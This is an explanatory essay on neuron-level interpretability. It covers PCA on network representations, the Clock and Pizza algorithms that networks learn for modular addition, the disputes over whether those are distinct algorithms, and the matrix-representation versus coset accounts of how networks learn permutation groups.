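# Whether neural networks learn low-dimensional representations that teach us about their subject, and what this means for neuron-level interpretability

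## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs match a set of examples. People design the training, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from an input to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method from the weights and from the intermediate numbers the network produces on the way to an output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural testing, which studies only the network's inputs and outputs.

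Much work in the field uses small arithmetic problems, where researchers can generate all the data they want and already know the right answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which means the count returns to 0 after 58, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. The networks gave the same sums, but small changes to the settings and starting weights led to qualitatively different algorithms, meaning the sequences of steps from input to answer. The researchers named two of these algorithms the Clock and the Pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of an algorithm side by side.

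If a task this simple has several solutions, a careful description of one network may not apply to the next, and is even less likely to teach anyone about arithmetic. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) start from this worry and ask whether it limits the use of neuron-level interpretability, which explains a network from its weights and internal numbers. They ask how a model makes its predictions, but also "What can the model tell us about the data?" They argue that networks with thousands of internal dimensions can learn representations that vary along only a few, and that these can give people an understanding of the subject that the predictions alone do not. They tried this on nuclear physics and report internal patterns that resemble the terms of a formula from 1935. They do not claim that every network contains such a lesson, and they concede that a network's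 low-dimensional structure may not correspond to any simple theory.

### Inside a network

A neuron is one unit of a network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The output for a given input is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. A layer of 2,048 neurons turns every input into a list of 2,048 activations. We can picture this list as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, one axis per neuron.

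When an input is not already a list of numbers, as with the integer 7, the network stores a list for it, called an embedding. Embeddings start out random and change during training along with the weights. Each list gives the coordinates of a point, and the network's representation of its inputs is the pattern these points form, either in the embeddings or in a later layer. The pattern includes which items lie close together, fall in a row or sit on a circle.

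Before training starts, researchers choose the hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and their width. They also choose a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, including the starting weights. Changing only the seed gives a network with the same design but different starting weights. For the networks in their main pictures, Kitouni and colleagues used two layers, a width of 2,048 and seed 0. They also set a weight decay of 0.01. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. It shrinks each weight slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if that continues to reduce the error. This pushes the network towards compact solutions.

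A network with this many weights can fit its training examples in two ways. It can memorise them, in effect storing a lookup table that is no help with new inputs, or it can generalise by finding a regularity that also gives good answers for inputs outside the training set. Training error does not distinguish the two, so researchers hold back part of the data and test the network on that. The difference matters here because a network can memorise its examples without learning any regularity in the subject, so there is little reason to expect one inside a network that has done so.

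### Principal component analysis

Nobody can draw a cloud of points in 2,048 dimensions. The usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the principal components, or PCs. (In matrix terms they are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, in order of their eigenvalues.)

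This table illustrates the procedure with an invented layer of three neurons. The left side shows the layer's activations for four inputs, A to D, and the two columns on the right show the result of applying PCA to those activations.

| Item | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Position on PC1 | Position on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | −9 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.8 | 7.9 | 8.2 | −3 | −0.3 |
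| C | 5.8 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 3 | −0.3 |
| D | 8.2 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 9 | 0.3 |

Subtracting each neuron's average (5, 10 and 10) turns A into (−2.8, −5.9, −6.2). The centred points vary most along the direction (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), which is PC1. A's position on PC1 is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of these two lists: −2.8 × 1/3 − 5.9 × 2/3 − 6.2 × 2/3 = −9. The points vary very little along the next direction, PC2, which is (2/3, 1/3, −2/3). The squares of the positions on PC1 sum to 180 and those on PC2 to 0.36, so PC1 accounts for 99.8% of the variance and PC2 for the remaining 0.2%. The points do not vary at all along the third direction.

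One number per item can therefore nearly replace three. PC1 alone reconstructs A as (2, 4, 4), compared with the true values of (2.2, 4.1, 3.8). PC1 combines all three neurons, so it doesn't correspond to any single one.

PCA has two limits that affect any result based on it. First, it fits a flat surface to the data. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes its original purpose as finding the closest linear manifold to a set of points. One number fixes a position on a circle or a helix, but PCA therefore needs two components for the circle and three for the helix. Second, PCA can produce shapes that are not in the data. Kitouni and colleagues cite work on "phantom oscillations", wave-like components that arise from noise, smooth change over time or space, or small misalignments between observations, when nothing in the data oscillates. Anyone who finds circles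 and spirals in a network has to rule this out. Kitouni and colleagues argue that their patterns, which include a split between even and odd numbers, are richer than noise would produce.

### Why a few dimensions might be enough

Part of the reason lies in the data. The manifold hypothesis holds that real-world data recorded as long lists of numbers concentrate near a surface (a manifold) with far fewer dimensions. For example, a few quantities such as pose and lighting determine the thousands of pixel values in a photograph of a given object. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) argues that meaningful pictures must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, because pixels drawn at random almost never form one. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of between 25 and 40 dimensions for ImageNet,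 a large collection of photographs, and an older finding that three-by-three-pixel patches, each described by nine numbers, cluster around a two-dimensional surface.

The manifold hypothesis remains controversial as a general claim, and it cannot hold where the measured quantities are independent of one another. Even for images, a single surface seems too simple, since Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that common image datasets lie on several disconnected pieces with different numbers of dimensions. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) separates the local hypothesis, which concerns one given dataset, from the global hypothesis, which concerns most real datasets, and a study of one subject depends only on the local one.

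Training also helps make representations low-dimensional. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that a network sorting inputs into categories can drop any variation that doesn't affect the sorting. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites measurements from 2019 in which image classifiers compressed their inputs into fewer and fewer dimensions from the first layer to the last. Weight decay adds further pressure towards simpler representations.

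The balance between these two sources differs from case to case. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, but Kitouni and colleagues represent a nucleus in the input as two integers, its numbers of protons and neutrons, so the network adds all the extra dimensions. Any simplicity in that case has to come from regularities in the quantities to be predicted, or from training. We may learn nothing about nuclei from simplicity that comes from training. Kitouni and colleagues suspect, for example, that weight decay is why the shapes they found are round.

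### Three claims and their evidence

The statement that a network "has learned a low-dimensional representation of its subject" combines three claims, each of which can be true while another is false.

**The representation has few dimensions.** This claim is about the shape of a cloud of points, and variance explained is the right evidence for it. The 99.8% in the worked example is enough to establish the claim for those four points.

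**The network uses those dimensions.** Variance explained is poor evidence for this claim, as an experiment by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues shows. They first reported it in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) and returned to it in *Representation biases* (2025). They trained a network to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, until it got both right on examples outside its training data. In the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The leading components clearly separated the inputs by the easy property but showed no clear trace of the hard one, although the network computed both equally reliably. Similarly, PC2 in the invented table explains only 0.2% of the variance, but its sign alone separates A and D from B and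 C, so a later layer could depend on it completely.

The evidence needed comes from interventions, in which researchers change an internal quantity and record what happens to the output. In activation patching, a standard form described by Barez and colleagues, they replace chosen activations with values from another run, zero or an average, then run the rest of the computation as usual. Kitouni and colleagues used a version suited to PCA. They kept a layer's first few principal components, set the others to zero, converted the result back into activations and passed it through the rest of the network, which kept most of its accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues call a pattern a representation only if the information can be read from it consistently and changing it changes the behaviour in the expected way.

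**We can learn something true about the subject from the dimensions.** Studying the network alone cannot establish this, because a direction the network uses constantly may still reflect weight decay, a quirk of the dataset or a mistake. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) separate two activities that interpretability research tends to blur. An auditor examines a model to learn about the model itself, sceptically checking it against known facts or standards. A scientist uses the model to learn about the world, and has to trust it to some degree because the answer isn't already known. They add that models trained in the usual way can show only associations between inputs and outputs, so conclusions about causes need further assumptions.

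The third claim therefore needs a check outside the network, which can be an established theory, a new measurement, or a formula that predicts well without the network. These checks differ in strength. Agreement with a known theory shows that the network represents something real, but nobody has learned anything new from it yet.

### Two senses of "neuron-level"

Strictly, neuron-level interpretability means explaining a network one neuron at a time. It works best if each neuron responds to a single concept, an idea that *ConceptTracer* (2026) links to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that fires for one particular person. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a neuron's activation is high for the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and altering the neuron shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic,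 meaning they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce a well-known example from an image network, a single unit that responds to cat heads, car bodies, and bees.

In its loose sense, the term also covers directions that combine many neurons, such as PC1 in the worked example. Whether single neurons deserve special attention depends partly on which part of the network is being studied. In a layer that applies a simple function to each neuron separately, the individual axes have a computational role, and Barez and colleagues call this a privileged basis. In the stream of numbers that runs between the layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models, no operation singles out any axis, and the information may lie along any direction. Embeddings feed directly into that stream. Although their title mentions neurons, Kitouni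 and colleagues work almost entirely with principal components of embeddings and activations, so their work fits the loose sense. Evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret therefore counts against the strict programme but has little effect on theirs.

### The sceptical argument

Put as strongly as the literature allows, the case against learning about a subject from the inside of a network runs as follows.

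1. Networks that learn the same task from the same examples, and do it equally well, can use different algorithms. Seeds and hyperparameters decide which. This is the finding of Zhong and colleagues.
2. Even one trained network can fit several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). It was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations, and more than one passed the field's own tests with a perfect score.
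3. The parts of a network do not individually stand for things in the subject. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that weights and single units have no counterpart in the world, because training spreads information across many of them and nothing in it enforces a neater arrangement.
4. Where networks give the same answers and differ inside, the difference reflects how each was trained and tells us nothing about the subject.
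5. Neuron-level interpretability describes the very things that differ in this way.
6. Its findings therefore hold for the one network under study, and it has little to offer anyone who wants to learn about the subject.

Kitouni and colleagues accept premise 1, stating that large enough changes to a network's design or settings can produce different algorithms that all generalise. Others do not accept the premise as stated. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents the Clock and the Pizza as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Kitouni and colleagues use their work on nuclear physics to challenge premise 5. They report that certain properties of the representation recurred among the networks that generalised, and an interpreter can study those properties.

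Barez and colleagues name two views about how much recurs from one network to another. "Weak universality" is the view that separately trained networks converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode them differently. "Strong universality" is the view that the representations themselves converge. The sceptic's conclusion requires both views to be false, at least for the subject being studied.

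## Modular addition: two algorithms for one task

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument rests on modular addition, a task small enough to write out in full. Given two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, the network has to output a + b modulo p. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, and trained each network on a random 80% of them. The input doesn't indicate that 8 comes after 7 or that 0 follows 58, so any order among the embeddings has to come from training.

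Most of the networks in this work are one-layer transformers. Such a network looks up the embeddings of a and b. A step called attention then computes a weight for each and adds up the weighted results. A layer of neurons processes the sum. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the candidate with the highest logit.

### A circle in the embeddings

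Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted the first two principal components of its 256-dimensional embeddings at several stages of training. The plot showed no pattern early on, when the network had soon learned every training example but still failed on new sums. Later its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%, a delayed success that researchers call "grokking", and the 53 points moved into a circle at the same time. Liu and colleagues caution that any projection can miss structure, so the early embeddings may have had some that the plots did not show.

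They also explained why orderly embeddings help with new sums. Suppose a network adds the embeddings of the two numbers and passes on only the total. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, as they might be for ordinary addition, those of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8. A network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 in training then also gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. Modular addition wraps around, so the line has to close into a ring.

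In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that it used several circles. Each circle is divided into 113 equal steps and has a frequency, k, which is the number of steps around the circle from one number to the next. At k = 1 the numbers appear in order, while at k = 14, 0 and 1 are 14 steps apart. Because 113 is prime, every number still gets its own place. The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

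### The Clock: adding angles

Nanda and colleagues recovered the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues later named the Clock. For a single circle, it works as follows.

1. Place each number on the circle. The number t goes to the angle wt, where w = 360° × k/p, so its coordinates are (cos wt, sin wt).
2. Add the angles of a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
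   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb
3. Compare the result with the position of each candidate c. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products gives the logit: cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p, which is exactly the condition for a correct answer.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. In coordinates, 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1), and step 2 combines them into (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°. The answer 1 gets a logit of 1, while its neighbours 0 and 2 get cos 30° ≈ 0.87.

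In step 2, the network must multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. A neuron only adds up weighted inputs and clips the total, but attention can multiply because it computes weights from the inputs and then multiplies the embeddings by those weights. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, these weights varied as waves in a and b. Two of the four attention heads (copies of the attention step that run in parallel) multiplied such a wave by an embedding wave of the same frequency.

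In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula built from waves of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the activations. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula's values, the network's loss rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Deleting the five key frequencies from the logits reduced the network's performance to chance, whereas deleting all the other frequencies slightly improved it. These interventions are good evidence that the network uses the circles.

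One circle would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would get logits almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. Adding the logits from several circles leaves a clear peak only at the correct answer.

### The Pizza: averaging points

The Clock's products depend on attention weights that vary with the input. In a network they call Model A, Zhong and colleagues made the weights constant, so that attention could only add. Model A learned the task anyway. Its embeddings still form circles, but it works with the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle. The same trigonometry gives the midpoint's coordinates as

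cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front sets the distance from the centre, and where it is negative the midpoint lies on the opposite side. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, as the six pairs that add up to 1 on a 12-hour clock illustrate:

| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
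|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0°, 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 2 and 11 | 60°, 330° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 3 and 10 | 90°, 300° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 4 and 9 | 120°, 270° | 195° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 150°, 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 6 and 7 | 180°, 210° | 195° | 0.97 |

Each of the twelve answers has its own line, 15° from the next. The points nearest to a given line fill two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the algorithm its name. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is 0.26 from the centre at an angle of 15°, so it falls on the line for 1.

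To get from a slice to an answer, the network doubles the midpoint's angle. Doubling sends both 15° and 195° to 30°, the position of 1 on the original circle. Neurons can do this without multiplying inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two agree at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. A pair of neurons produces an absolute value, with one passing on x when x is positive and the other −x when x is negative. For 10 + 3, the simplest version that Zhong and colleagues write down gives a doubled angle of about 27° instead of 30°, which is still closer to 1 than to any other hour.

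Trained networks use more terms than this. In a simplified network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced 44 neurons that together served a single circle. They ran through the inputs and examined the outputs to establish that these neurons double the angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, this method treats the layer as a black box and doesn't explain how it doubles the angle.

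The last step is the same as in the Clock, a comparison with the position of each candidate. It gives the logit

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the right answer scores 0.26 and its neighbours score 0.22.

Liu and colleagues had already shown that, in a toy network with two-dimensional embeddings, you can find the answer by locating the midpoint of two embeddings on a plot, and they used the phrase "pizza slice" in their description. Kitouni, who co-wrote that paper, later worked with other colleagues who reported a similar computation in their nuclear network.

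### Opposite points and extra circles

The Pizza algorithm fails when a and b lie opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, even though the sums are different (1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10). In both cases the extra factor is cos 90° = 0, so every candidate answer gets the same logit, zero.

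With an odd modulus such as 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are nearly opposite at frequency 17, where the factor is only 0.03. Their factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network adds the logits from all its circles, so the circles at frequencies 3 and 44 make up for the weak signal at frequency 17.

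Zhong and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the embeddings from a few principal components at a time, which they call circle isolation. With only the first two components, which hold one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the extra factor predicts. With the first six components, or three circles, it got 91.4% right. (A footnote in the paper gives 99.7% for the three main circles.)

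Model A also contains a companion for each main circle, with every angle doubled. On a doubled 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 both land on 60°, so their midpoint is at full distance from the centre. Their sum, 8, is at 240° on the original circle, directly opposite 60°. The network uses the companion circle with its sign reversed, so 8 gets the highest score. These companions matter little by the end of training. Alone, they give 16.7% accuracy, and without them the network still gets 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the companions form early to compensate for the main circles' weak spots and that weight decay later prunes them.

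### Telling two accurate networks apart

Zhong and colleagues compared Model A with Model B, a transformer with ordinary attention. Both solve the task, and both have circular embeddings.

| Measure | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the first six principal components | 91.4% | 100% |

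(One sentence in the paper has the two labels the wrong way round.)

Zhong and colleagues measured gradient symmetricity, which is how closely a logit's gradients with respect to a's embedding and b's embedding point the same way. Each gradient lists how much the logit would change if that embedding moved slightly in each direction. A network that only averages its inputs responds identically to a small move in either embedding, so the two gradients are the same. In the Clock, the inputs multiply each other, so the effect of moving a depends on where b is, and the gradients generally differ.

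Distance irrelevance is calculated from only the logits of correct answers. It is the spread of these logits among input pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. If the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as the Pizza's extra factor implies, distance irrelevance is near 0. Zhong and colleagues found typical values from 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for the Clock.

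They also checked the formulas directly. With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza's formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits for each of the three circles, and the Clock's formula explained about 75%. The two formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so any good Pizza will fit the Clock's formula fairly well, and the 75% does not mean that Model A is partly a Clock.

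Some of this evidence tells us less about learning than the rest. Model A's symmetric gradients follow largely from its design, because constant attention gives the neurons little more than the sum of the two embeddings. Zhong and colleagues prove that any symmetric, linear combination of the coordinates of two points on a circle contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Since Model A can only add its embeddings, something like the Pizza is hard to avoid once those embeddings are circular.

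Nobody could tell the two models apart by their answers. The logits give a hint, through distance irrelevance, but the rest of the evidence required access to the networks' internals, including gradients at the embeddings and the removal of chosen principal components. For the Clock, Nanda and colleagues also studied single neurons. The sceptic's best example therefore depends on tools from neuron-level interpretability, in both the strict and the loose sense. This does not refute the sceptic, who doubts only that the tools' findings apply beyond one network.

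### Attention and width

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied the architecture continuously between Model A and Model B using a setting called the attention rate. It blends constant attention weights (at 0) with the weights the network computes (at 1). They trained many one-layer networks of width 128, each with a random attention rate, and another set in which the width also varied, from 32 to 512.

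Among the networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates gave Pizzas and high rates gave Clocks, with a sharp transition between them. The attention rate needed to get a Clock rose almost linearly with the network's width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention, since an attention weight remains a single number however long the embeddings are. The transition persisted when they changed the neurons' clipping function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

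The boundary is not absolute. Zhong and colleagues extrapolated from the boundary to networks of width 1,024 with full attention, and "after several tries" they obtained one that met their definition of a Pizza. They also expect hybrid networks near the boundary, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one run with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

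### Networks without a circle

The experiments so far leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its first four principal components matched pure waves with an average score of at least 99.5%. Among networks that answered every held-back sum correctly, 34.31% of those with one layer passed, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the rest had embeddings that formed a line, and some had embeddings that formed a looping curve in three dimensions. They left the analysis of these networks to later work, so nobody has yet described the algorithm that most of their accurate networks use.

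These percentages probably understate how common circles are. If two circles account for nearly the same amount of variance, PCA can return components that mix them, so a network that has circles can fail the test. Even allowing for this, the percentages fit poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the two-dimensional circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition and includes the work of Zhong and colleagues among those studies.

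The training method seems to explain part of the gap. Nanda and colleagues analysed networks of different depths, with different moduli and amounts of training data, and reported that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the Clock. They also trained networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, in place of weight decay. These networks reached accuracies of 99.6% or more, but their embeddings no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. Without weight decay or a substitute, the networks memorised their examples and did not generalise. This supports the earlier worry about simplicity that comes from training, since the tidy circles reflect the pressure towards compact solutions as well as the arithmetic.

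### A challenge to the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that Zhong and colleagues found two different algorithms. They grouped each network's neurons by frequency and applied PCA to each group's inputs (the weighted sums before clipping). If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, these inputs should lie on a circle. In networks with full attention, the inputs instead filled a disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do, and two components explained over 99% of the variance. Zhong and colleagues had released one of these networks as a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

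They back this with hundreds of newly trained networks and a theorem. The new networks were trained with different settings, such as small batches, whereas Zhong and colleagues processed the whole training set at once, so they may not be the kind that produced the original Clocks. The theorem assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with no products of the two. The Clock cannot arise under that assumption, so the dispute is then about how well the assumption fits. Nanda and colleagues did find product terms in their neurons, but they fitted the activations after clipping, and clipping a sum of waves creates such terms by itself.

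The released Clock is the hardest evidence for Zhong and colleagues to explain, since differences in training cannot account for it, but it is not decisive. A disc in the neurons' inputs does not by itself explain why Model B's gradients are so asymmetric, or why the difference between its inputs affects its logits so little. The missing 1% of variance could also matter to the output, for the reason Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated with their easy and hard properties. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* holds that both procedures are versions of one abstract algorithm, but that is a broader question than the one in dispute here.

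### What the seed changes

A researcher who wants to learn about a subject from a network can fix one design and repeat the training with new seeds to see what recurs, so it matters whether the variety comes from the design or from the seed. In the main experiments of Zhong and colleagues, each run had its own attention rate, and often its own width, as well as its own starting weights, so the boundary between Clock and Pizza is a finding about design.

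How the two embeddings enter the network also has a large effect. When Zhong and colleagues placed them side by side instead of adding them, in a network without attention, the embeddings were less often circular and distance irrelevance was very high. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues agree that this change matters. In their side-by-side networks, the neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which needs four principal components to describe instead of two.

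The clearest evidence about seeds comes from Nanda and colleagues, who trained their network five times with nothing changed but the seed. By their tests all five used the Clock, with different frequencies:

| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Because 113 is prime, reordering the numbers can turn any of these circles into any other. Someone who studied only the main network would be wrong to think that 14 has a special role in arithmetic modulo 113, but right that the numbers form a ring and that the network uses it to add.

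There are signs that seeds can affect more than this, and five runs of one design cannot rule it out. The side-by-side networks of Zhong and colleagues shared one design and width, but only some had circular embeddings, so the random choices in a run can evidently decide whether a circle forms at all. Producing the Pizza at width 1,024 also took several attempts with the same settings.

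## Group operations: whether the different algorithms are one at a higher level

The Clock and Pizza algorithms compute a sum from two points on a circle in different ways, but they start from the same circles and finish with the same comparison, so they may be two versions of one procedure. If so, they no longer support premise 1 of the sceptical argument, for which they are the best-known example. Researchers have looked for such a procedure across a family of tasks, the operations of mathematical groups, and disagree about what they found.

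### Groups, permutations and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the set. Combining any member with the identity, which is also in the set, leaves that member unchanged, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. When you combine several members in a row, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair you combine first. The numbers 0 to n − 1 with addition modulo n form the cyclic group Cₙ, whose identity is 0. In C₁₂, which is addition on a 12-hour clock, the inverse of 3 is 9.

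The rearrangements of n items, called permutations, form the symmetric group Sₙ. You combine two permutations by doing one and then the other, and the order matters. If you swap the first two items of 1 2 3 and then reverse the row, you get 3 1 2. If you reverse the row first and then swap, you get 2 3 1. S₅ has 120 permutations, so a network that learns it has to handle 14,400 pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on a random 40% of these pairs and tests on the remaining 8,640, which combine the same permutations in new ways.

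A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the six permutations of four items that leave item 4 in last place. Combining all six with one permutation from outside the subgroup gives a coset, such as the six permutations that put item 4 first. The subgroup and its cosets divide all 24 permutations into four sets of six, according to where item 4 ends up. In C₆, the subgroup {0, 3} has the cosets {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and the numbers in each of the three sets have the same remainder when divided by 3. If a group has prime size, as C₅₉ does, its only subgroups are itself and the identity alone, so it has no useful cosets.

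### One algorithm for every group

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It uses a mathematical representation of the group, which assigns a square matrix to each member so that multiplying the matrices of a and b gives the matrix of ab. This differs from a network's representation of its inputs. In modular addition, the number t gets the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle wt, and each frequency w gives its own matrix representation.

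Every finite group has a fixed list of irreducible matrix representations, which don't break down into smaller ones. S₅ has six, apart from the trivial one that assigns 1 to everything. The smallest, called sign, assigns 1 to permutations you can make with an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation and one other use 4 × 4 matrices, two use 5 × 5, and one uses 6 × 6.

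The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices of a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix of ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix of c's inverse and add up the diagonal entries. The total is the logit, and it is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

For the rotations of modular addition, the total is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit. The Clock is therefore this algorithm applied to a cyclic group.

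Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea on a network with one layer of 128 neurons, trained on S₅. It had learned only the sign and standard matrices. Its embeddings of the 120 permutations spanned only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for each entry of a standard matrix plus one for the sign. The two patterns of logits that the algorithm predicts explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and predictions from those two patterns alone had a 70% lower loss than the network's own predictions.

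In the neurons, too, the variance a component explains is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. In the 119 neurons devoted to the standard matrices, the entries for a and b explained 39.6% and 37.1% of the variance, and those for ab only 11.3%. But removing the part for ab raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, far worse than the 4.8 of random guessing, while removing the parts for a and b had no effect.

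Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used the algorithm. The matrices varied across 50 seeds on S₅. The sign and standard matrices were the most common, the other 4 × 4 matrices and the two 5 × 5 kinds appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 matrices never appeared. Most networks used two kinds, but some used more. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, because the group fixes the list of possible matrices and the seed determines which of them a network uses.

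### The same networks, explained by cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up for S₅ and S₆ and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of multiplying signs. Instead, almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and all the permutations in a coset shared a value.

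One of their example neurons helps to detect whether the combined permutation moves the item in place 5 to place 1. The permutation that acts first moves that item to some place i. The permutation that acts second moves the item in some place j to place 1. The combined permutation moves the item from place 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first permutation, by i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
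| Input from the second permutation, by j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs sum to 2(i − j), which is zero only when the places match. The neuron clips negative totals to zero, so it fires for 10 of the 25 combinations of i and j, and each time it rules out the answers that put item 5 in place 1. A partner neuron with the signs reversed covers the other 10 mismatches. With enough such neurons for every pair of places, the network can rule out every permutation except the right one.

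Stander and colleagues support this account with evidence from 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆. They compared every neuron with every subgroup of its network's group (156 for S₅ and 1,455 for S₆). By their measure, over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, most of them by a factor of more than a million. When they removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern, 126 of the 128 S₅ networks lost no accuracy.

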